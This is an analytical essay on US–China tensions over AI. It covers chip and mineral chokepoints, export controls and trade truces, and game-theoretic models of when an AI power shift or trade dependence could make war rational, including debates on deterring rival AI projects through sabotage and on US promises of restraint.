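# US–China tensions over AI: the risk of great power war and whether economic treaties can limit protectionist trade policy

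## The AI supply chain, trade restrictions and treaties in outline

The United States and China have the world's two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and each controls goods that the other needs to build AI. The US government keeps the best AI processors, and many of the machines for making them, out of China. China requires licences to export the metals used in magnets, optical fibre and specialised chips, and has at times stopped those exports.

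This contest raises the questions of whether it could end in a great power war, meaning direct armed conflict between the two countries, and whether trade treaties or bilateral deals can limit the restrictions. The two questions are linked because a government targeted by a restriction cannot observe the motive behind it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended the chip controls of October 2022 by saying that the United States must "maintain as large a lead as possible" over China. A Chinese official could easily read that as a plan to hold China down, even if an American official meant it as a precaution. Ryan Hass, who quotes Sullivan in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a 2025 collection of short essays, warns that leaders who see AI only as a race will come to treat everything the other side does as a threat.

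Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma. One state protects itself, the other feels less safe and responds in kind, and both end up more exposed. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) extend the idea from weapons to supply chains. They argue that each country has good reasons to stop depending on the other, but that a country that depends on nobody has less to lose from a war. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a more direct route to war, in which the United States keeps tightening its controls and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. If these writers are right, an agreement that limited the restrictions would lower the risk of war as well as the price of chips. Analysts who expect a conflict soon might, as Pham and Scholten concede, prefer to keep the technological edge, and they would see such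 an agreement as a mistake.

### From ore to data centre

An advanced AI chip, the kind on which companies train and run their most capable models, has two main parts: a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that store data and feed it to the logic die. According to the research institute Epoch AI, both parts sit on a slab of densely wired silicon; Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres to get the computing power, or compute, for training and running models. Several steps in producing compute are chokepoints, meaning that one firm or country controls the step and nobody else can soon take its place.

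China's chokepoints are in minor metals, at the bottom of the supply chain. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts China's share of the world's primary gallium at 99%. The United States has produced none since 1987. Gallium is used in wafers for laser diodes, telecommunications equipment, defence electronics and high-performance computers, but American buyers imported only about $15 million worth of the metal in 2025. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025. The average import price rose by about 30% over 2025, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled, so China's 99% share did not let it cut the United States off. Supply from third countries probably explains much of this, since Canada and Japan had both been selling the United States more gallium metal than China had.

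*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that China refines nearly all of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026). Almost every strong permanent magnet contains one or the other, including the magnets inside chipmaking machines. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the core of the optical fibre that data centres need in large quantities. A new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, so China will keep this leverage through the decade even if other countries succeed in diversifying their supply.

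Further up the supply chain, the United States and its partners have control. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the chips, using software mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens. Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and Pham and Scholten point out that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. ASML buys its light sources and optics from Germany, and Japan supplies many of the specialty chemicals.

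Taiwan produces virtually all of the leading AI chips, according to Lawfare. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* gives the often-repeated figure of 90% for the most advanced chips of every kind. Goujon and colleagues provide more precise data on manufacturing capacity. Chipmakers label their manufacturing generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres. TSMC also does the packaging that joins logic and memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks this packaging as one of three critical components, along with logic wafers and HBM.

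Three companies supply the world's HBM. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. The United States bans sales of HBM to China, and Goujon and colleagues expect this memory, more than the logic dies, to cap China's output of finished AI chips.

At the last step, the data centre, American companies spent ten times as much on infrastructure as Chinese companies did in 2025, but China is ahead on electricity. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 it will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so the 280 gigawatts would be equivalent to roughly 110. That would still be enough power to match total American compute, but China does not have the chips to use it.

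The dependence is mutual but unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. However, most of the upper chokepoints belong to firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the US government can use them only as long as it can persuade or compel those countries to cooperate.

### Taiwan as chip source and possible battlefield

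The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it, although it has never governed the island. Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and currency. The United States recognises the government in Beijing as the government of China and "acknowledges" its position on Taiwan without endorsing it. The United States also sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether American forces would defend the island. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is also where a war between the United States and China is most likely to start. According to the data site Voronoi, Chinese forces encircled the island and simulated blockades of its key ports in the exercise "Justice Mission 2025".

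Many people have thought that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because an attack would wreck supplies that China needs too. Lawfare points out that American export controls have increasingly cut China off from Taiwan's most advanced chips, so China has less to lose from a disruption. Pham and Scholten reply that captured factories would produce nothing without Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and that ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely. This is a good reason not to invade for the sake of the factories, but a weaker reason not to blockade the island, and Pham and Scholten grant that the deterrent works best against a full-scale invasion. It also doesn't address China's older motives, which have nothing to do with chips.

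### The instruments, and why their purpose is hard to read

A tariff is a tax on imports. The United States charges 3% on gallium metal, although no American firm mines or smelts it. An export control forbids the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it, as with the American ban on HBM sales to China. A subsidy is public money for a favoured industry. The largest American example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides over $50 billion for chip factories in the United States. China's third national chip fund holds $47.5 billion.

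Governments can also impose purchase bans, which forbid their own companies to buy certain products. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to the American think tank IFP. Under investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic firms and may block them. In 2017 President Trump blocked a fund with Chinese backing from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip company.

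The term AI protectionism covers all of these measures when they favour a country's own AI industry or deny a rival's, whatever reason the government gives, since such reasons are hard to check. A tariff normally helps domestic sellers, while an export control hurts them, at least at first. Nvidia's lost sales in China are therefore some evidence that the American chip controls did not begin as a favour to industry. But the controls also helped Chinese competitors. Goujon and colleagues find that the China sales of the five leading foreign makers of chipmaking equipment shrank at 3% a year in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while those of the top five Chinese makers grew at 36%. In AI chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least on rated performance, after tighter American rules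 interrupted Nvidia's exports. The controls thus helped Huawei in roughly the way a steep Chinese tariff would have.

Governments blur the line further when they bargain with their own security measures. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recounts that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the resumption of Nvidia's sales to China as a concession to get Chinese minerals moving again. In December 2025, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced that it would also approve sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Trading chips for minerals is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are too dangerous to sell. But selling can also have a security rationale, since IFP notes that policymakers may want American chips in China to deny Huawei the market. An outsider cannot tell from the sale alone which reasoning lay behind it.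 Trade law faces the same difficulty, because its security exception lets a state break the rules to protect its essential security interests.

### Treaties, bilateral agreements and truces

An economic treaty is a binding agreement between states on trade or investment. The broadest are the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which bind more than 160 members, including the United States, China and, as a "separate customs territory", Taiwan. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case before a panel of adjudicators. The WTO cannot punish members itself, but if the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise trade barriers against it. This works better for large economies than for small ones.

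A bilateral trade agreement binds two parties, and enforcement depends on its terms. Some agreements provide for arbitrators, while others let each party withdraw its concessions if it feels cheated. Such an agreement need not reduce restrictions, and it can spread export controls to a third country. Goujon and colleagues cite the US–Malaysia agreement of October 2025, in which the United States made a trade deal conditional on Malaysia's alignment with American export controls, which discourages Malaysia from buying Huawei's AI chips.

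A truce is a temporary agreement to suspend trade measures, with no court or arbitrator to enforce it. The United States and China agreed to one in Busan, South Korea, in late 2025. Among other things, China postponed for one year a rule that would have required a Chinese licence for cross-border sales, anywhere in the world, of magnets containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. If either side cheats on a truce, the other can only reinstate the measures it suspended. The truce therefore depends on each side still being able to hurt the other, and a country can weaken it without breaking any promise by finding new suppliers.

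### The gap between the two AI industries in late 2026

In the quality of their models the two countries are months apart. In compute the distance is much greater.

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. News reports usually give the gap as a percentage, which makes it seem much smaller. In December 2025, V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 144.6 on the index, 6% below the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini had already scored 144.9 in April of that year, which put V3.2 seven and a half months behind.

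The percentages for 2026 need the same caution, and they come from different sets of tests:

- The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave 2.7% in April.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.
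- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gave about 3% in October.

Later that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came fourth in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). But in the most recent assessment, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned at the end of November of a lag of up to nine months. Ahmed pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

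Models with similar scores on general tests can also differ widely in a skill that matters to armed forces. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation of hacking ability in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. 박 writes that by October DeepSeek had come second overall in a cybersecurity ranking. These were different tests, so they do not prove that China caught up in three months, but the July figure may already be out of date.

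The sources agree far more on compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its own figures for China are lower bounds because so little information is available. Secrecy is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though, and there is a similar gap in production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for each chip's computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

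Chinese companies keep within months of the frontier on so little computing power partly through more efficient methods, which all the accounts mention, and partly through American technology. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute, with a wide margin of error. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation, though analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation. Nobody knows how much each of these causes contributes. Stricter enforcement would widen the gap if smuggling and distillation account for most of China's progress, but would change much less if efficiency does.

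The two governments may also want different things from AI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. But Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still committed to AGI, and Goujon and colleagues attribute the same aim to DeepSeek.

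## Theory: how a shift in AI power could make war rational

If a company in one country reached AGI first, the other country's government would have to either accept the result or try to stop it by force. Force looks plainly worse when both states have nuclear weapons, so any theory of how AI could lead to war has to explain why a rational government would use force.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) set out the version of this puzzle that writers on AI have since borrowed. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 15. Fighting is then worth 45 to A (60 minus 15) and 25 to B (40 minus 15). Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 leaves both better off than a war would. The width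 of that range, 30, is the two sides' combined cost of fighting, so there is room for a deal whenever war has a cost.

This shows that some familiar explanations of war are at best incomplete. The security dilemma can explain why two countries arm or cut off each other's chips and minerals, but not why two governments that both see a war coming fail to make a deal to avoid it. It also isn't enough that a state expects to gain more from war than it loses, because its rival could hand over part of those gains and spare both of them the fighting.

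Fearon argues that two obstacles can plausibly prevent a deal. One is private information that leaders have reason to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will hold later. Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, but thinks that governments can usually trade something else or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Being first to develop a decisive form of AI looks indivisible because only one country can be first, but the two countries could share the benefits if the one that came second could trust the winner to keep sharing.

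The argument treats each state as a single rational actor, so it covers only some of the ways a war could start. Fearon leaves out leaders whose biases lead them to misjudge a war's likely losses. He also leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens bear the losses, though he grants that such domestic causes matter a great deal in practice.

### Misjudging a rival's AI

If A and B in the example each put their own chance of winning at 70%, each now wants at least 55 of the 100 available, so no split can satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing information, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims.

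AI strength is particularly easy to misjudge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Published estimates of how far China lags behind the United States in AI disagree, even though they cover commercial products that anyone can test. Military systems are secret, which makes them harder to judge. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has broken into its networks. Rendall and colleagues conclude that both sides could go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning. They expect the risk to be greatest in a crisis, when officials would have to decide quickly while sorting through large amounts of AI-generated data.

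Governments can't easily fix this by talking. A government that proves it can get into a rival's networks also shows the rival what to repair, so it has a reason to hide its real strengths and claim ones it lacks.

However, overconfidence prevents a deal only if it outweighs the damage from fighting. If the war in the example did 25 of damage to each side instead of 15, each would settle for 45, and a deal would be possible even though both were still too optimistic. A nuclear war would do far more damage. Misjudgement about AI is therefore a better explanation for a war that both sides expect to keep small, such as a clash over a blockade of Taiwan, than for a deliberate all-out attack.

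### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A commitment problem can cause war even if both governments know everything about each other. The standard case is preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon argues that unequal growth is not enough to explain it. A rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. But it cannot guarantee that it will continue them once it is stronger, because it will then have no reason to and no court or police force can make it.

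A simple version of the model shows when this leads to war. Two states compete over a stake worth 1 in every period, forever. Each values a gain next period at d times the same gain today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1, so the whole stake is worth 1/(1 − d) today. The winner of a war keeps the stake permanently. The rising state would win a war now with probability p1, and a war in any later period with a higher probability p2. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

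If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it today is the whole stake for this one period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could win by fighting at that point, or nothing at all if fighting would by then be worth less than nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

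1 + d × max[0, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

The declining state attacks when attacking is worth more than waiting. If a later war would still be worth something to it, this condition reduces to d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

If d = 0.9, the whole stake is worth 10. If the two sides also start out even, with p1 = 0.50, an attack now is worth 5 − c.

| Rising state's chance of winning next period (p2) | What waiting is worth | The declining state attacks if |
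|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.05 − 0.9c | never |
| 0.58 | 4.78 − 0.9c | c is below 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 4.60 − 0.9c | c is below 4 |
| 0.80 | 2.80 − 0.9c, or 1 if c is above 2 | c is below 4 |

The formulas for waiting in the first three rows apply only while c is low enough for a later war to have positive value. When c is higher, waiting is worth 1. A rise to 0.55 never causes war, even if c is zero, because having the whole stake for one period more than compensates the declining state for the power it loses. A rise to 0.58 causes war if c is low. From 0.60 upwards, the limit on c stays at 4, because the declining state will not start a war that leaves it with less than the 1 it can get by taking today's offer and giving up everything afterwards.

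The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's power jumps from 0.50 to 0.70 in one period, war follows whenever its cost is below 4. The same rise in four steps of 0.05 never causes war, because the rising state can compensate the other state for each step as it comes. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is about whether AI would shift power in one large jump or in small steps.

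Nuclear weapons raise c. Losing several large cities would surely be worse for a country than losing 40% of whatever it was disputing, so c would exceed the limit of 4 out of 10. If c were 50, five times the value of the whole stake, no shift in power would make an attack worthwhile, even one that left the declining state no chance of winning later.

That result assumes that the worst outcome for a state that falls behind is to end up with nothing. Its leaders might fear conquest or destruction instead. Suppose that defeat, whether in battle or through giving in later, is worth −L rather than 0, and that the shift will leave the declining state with no chance of winning. The limit on c then rises from 4 to 4 + 0.4L. For leaders to accept a nuclear war costing 50, L would have to be above 115. They would have to think defeat more than twice as bad as the nuclear war, because in this example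 an attack still leaves them with a 50% chance of the same defeat.

### Applying the model to AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could produce a shift of this kind. Their framework, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version that the American research organisation RAND published, has four variables. They match the terms of the model fairly well:

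- The character of the expected shift in power, which is the move from p1 to p2 and its speed.
- How well an attack would work. In the model a war settles the matter for good, but a strike that set a rival back by a few months would buy much less.
- What an attack would cost, or c.
- Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, or that the rival will make extreme demands once it is stronger. This is where L comes from.

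Leaders face the most pressure to attack if they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the first country to develop it to keep its lead. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark notes that officials who explain to their leaders how powerful AI may become could be making an attack more likely.

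Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to an attack. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The model gives a reason to believe this second finding, even though people usually expect the state that is behind to attack. A state that alone has AGI is more likely to win a war now than after its rival catches up. If its chance of winning is 80% today and it expects only 50% later, it will attack at any cost below 7, compared with 4 for a state that starts out even. It would also know that AGI was real, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to go to war based on a forecast. Given how much of the world's AI compute is in the United States, it is more likely than China to have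 a monopoly to defend.

At present each government could see itself as the one losing ground. Chinese officials can point to the gap in compute, and American officials to how quickly China is adding power plants and chip factories. An export control affects both fears at once. To the extent that it works, it slows the Chinese rise that worries Washington and speeds up the American one that worries Beijing, so it can weaken one country's motive for preventive war only by strengthening the other's. (What leaders expect of future trade also enters into this, through a separate line of theory.)

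It is harder to establish what the leaders believe about AGI. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will mostly dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction, which would at least make a preventive war over it less likely. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, interprets reports on Chinese official thinking as showing no fear of imminent defeat. Rendall and colleagues, however, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A slogan is weak evidence of a plan, but a Chinese official who took it literally would have reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could see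 that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The nuclear part of this reasoning assumes that the weapons would still work. Some writers think that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The suggested routes include new kinds of weapons, crippling cyberattacks, a way to find and destroy every missile submarine and mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops every missile. Such an advantage would reduce c to a bearable level for the country that had it, while everyone else would face a p2 close to 1.

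Fearon answered this claim in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He writes that nuclear weapons changed warfare by letting a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. AI would take that safety away from a nuclear state only if it made possible either a first strike that destroys all of the state's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

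A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Even a very capable AI therefore could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the attack harder still by using decoys, moving weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon thinks a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to follow it with bombing or overthrow the government.

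A perfect defence faces even greater obstacles. Fearon notes that missiles can change course unpredictably, and that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A state that felt cornered could also smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reaches a similar conclusion about first strikes. An attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal by speculative AI-powered means would probably miss some of it, potentially leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation, which would make c, the cost of war, very large.

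Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can settle this in advance. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against treating any list of countermeasures as complete, but it could also be used against any claim that AI's abilities have limits. Fearon replies to arguments of this type that if we may imagine AI having any power, then the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research at once. Racing to get such powers first would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

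The more serious problem is that a leader may act on a false belief. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do. A leader who fears that a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike might therefore attack even if such a strike is impossible. Fearon partly agrees. He considers a planned first strike unlikely but sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to shoot first. He also expects countries to build more and different nuclear weapons to restore their confidence, which would create new dangers.

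Fearon's argument for peace is also weaker for Taiwan than for either country's homeland. He writes that nuclear weapons turn a conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore hold out against a side with better conventional forces. That makes the seizure of a capital very unlikely. A fight over something less vital is more plausible, and Fearon includes Taiwan among the places where the risk grows with how intensely each side cares. He allows that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on the island. But overall he expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground.

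Fearon argues persuasively that AI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. His argument is less reassuring about a limited war, such as one over Taiwan, in which both sides expect that neither will use nuclear weapons.

### Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that a decisive advantage in AI would be dangerous and propose to deter states from seeking one. Under their 2025 strategy, states would make clear that they will sabotage any project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. The expectation of sabotage would discourage states from pursuing such a monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

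In the RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal, and Mazarr's later essay restates the main objections. They do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and they argue that intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might be able to block the attack, which would give both countries a reason to rush. Mazarr most fears that each side would become almost paranoid about the other and ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

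The nuclear analogy is weak for related reasons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, but a research project has no such line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clear trigger and a credible response, and finds that it falls short. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

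Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. If so, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not any state adopts it as a strategy, and the useful task is to make it more stable. The bargaining model gives this argument some support. The losses from a nuclear war would be far too great to justify starting one for prevention, but those from covert sabotage would be small, and if c is low enough, even a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 is worth stopping. States could therefore quite plausibly be tempted to sabotage a rival's project. However, the RAND objections to relying on this temptation as a deterrent seem right, because a threat discourages a project only if the people running it know what would trigger an attack. Sabotage could also lead to the large losses it was meant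 to avoid if the target mistook it for the start of a larger attack.

Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make such attacks pointless by spreading out, hiding and protecting the facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to focus on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning a race. Protection doesn't depend on trust, because an attack that would fail isn't worth launching. Mazarr also argues that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer one country total dominance. If Mazarr is right, the shift in power resembles the rise from 0.50 to 0.70 in four steps, and there is little reason for a preventive war. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden jump might still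 act rashly.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A country with a growing lead could try to solve the commitment problem directly, by convincing its rivals that it will not use the lead against them. Patell and Guest examine this option for the United States. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as choosing not to pose that threat even when AI would make it easy. In the model, restraint is an attempt to reduce L.

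Patell and Guest argue that this would benefit the United States as well as its adversaries, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

Making the promise believable is much harder. Patell and Guest identify a "power shift problem", which is that how a government behaves while other states can still hold it in check reveals little about what it would do if they couldn't. Penalties that look large today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. They add a "type shift problem", which is that intentions change. One president's sincere promise does not bind the next, and the same president may want different things once complete dominance is within reach.

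Public promises, the simplest way for a government to commit itself, suffer from both problems. They work because breaking one can damage the government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need to care. An aggressive government could therefore make a promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. To rule that out, the penalty would have to be larger than everything such a government could hope to gain.

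Patell and Guest put more hope in "foreclosure guarantees", their term for steps that make later trampling difficult or impossible. Their wider list of restraint measures includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changes to the rules on who may use the systems and who may take the country to war. They class other ideas, such as escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically, as speculative. Most of these measures are hard for another country to verify. For example, a Chinese official could read a model's published specification and still not know whether the Pentagon was running the same model.

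Their conclusion depends on how certain the rival is. If everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power alone, making its restraint credible would be difficult and would probably take technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work. In reality, a rival would not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. If Chinese leaders gave each of these an even chance, independently of the others, they would put the danger of being trampled at one in eight. If American restraint lowered their estimate of the last chance to 20%, the danger would fall to one in 20. Even a promise of restraint that they only partly believed could therefore be enough to make nuclear war look like the worse risk.

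Restraint presupposes a lead in AI. Patell and Guest mention the alternatives of preserving a balance in AI capabilities between countries and not building superintelligence at all, but do not pursue them. Preserving a balance would mean letting China keep up, which contradicts the aim Sullivan gave for the chip controls.

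## Theory: when trade restrains war and when it provokes it

In the bargaining model, c is everything a state loses by fighting. This includes its trade with the enemy, so countries that trade heavily with each other should have more reason to keep the peace, an idea called the commercial peace. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (1996) traces the idea to Richard Cobden, a nineteenth-century British free trade campaigner who thought that trade gave each country an interest in the other's prosperity. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that a modern country could no longer get rich by conquest and that a war which destroyed its trade would be "commercially suicidal". In 1986 Richard Rosecrance argued that countries do better by selling to a world market than by seizing land.

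The First World War is hard for this theory to explain, because the European powers were trading with one another more than ever when the war began. Angell and Rosecrance both blame leaders who didn't see how much a war would cost. Copeland objects that Rosecrance's version is almost unfalsifiable, because whenever countries that trade heavily go to war, one can say that their leaders never accepted the role of peaceful traders.

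Realists, who think that states must look after their own security because no government stands above them, draw the opposite conclusion. A country that buys vital goods abroad can lose them in a crisis. Its economy would collapse without oil, for example, even though oil may be a small part of its import bill. Kenneth Waltz wrote that states therefore try to "control what they depend on" or to depend on less. John Mearsheimer added that a country that fears being cut off may try to take political control of the source, which brings it into conflict with the supplier or the supplier's other customers.

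The two theories disagree most clearly about unequal relationships. Liberals expect the more dependent country to be more reluctant to fight, while realists expect it to be the one that attacks. China is the more dependent country in semiconductors. According to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, considerable evidence supports both theories, which suggests that each describes only some situations.

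### Trade expectations

In Copeland's theory, whether trade restrains war or provokes it depends much less on current trade than on trade expectations, meaning what leaders believe about their country's future access to markets and supplies.

Copeland measures a country's dependence by comparing its economy with one that never traded. In the article's example, an economy of 100 units grows to 110 by trading with a partner. If the partner then stops trading, the economy falls to 85 because its factories now run on imported goods. Compared with never trading, the country gains 10 units if trade continues and loses 15 if the partner ends it.

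Let p be the leaders' estimate of the chance that trade will continue. Peace is then worth 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15. Suppose that a war against a rival of similar strength is worth −4. The table compares this country with a less dependent one, which gains 4 from trade and would lose 5 if trade were cut off.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, highly dependent state | Value of peace, less dependent state |
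|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | −5 | −1.4 |
| 10% | −12.5 | −4.1 |

If the highly dependent state sees a 90% chance that trade will continue, it has no reason to attack. At 40%, peace is worth −5 to it, so its leaders might choose war even though they expect a net loss from it. War becomes the better choice below 44% for this state and below 11% for the less dependent one. If the less dependent state stood to lose less than 4 from a cut-off, war would never be its better choice.

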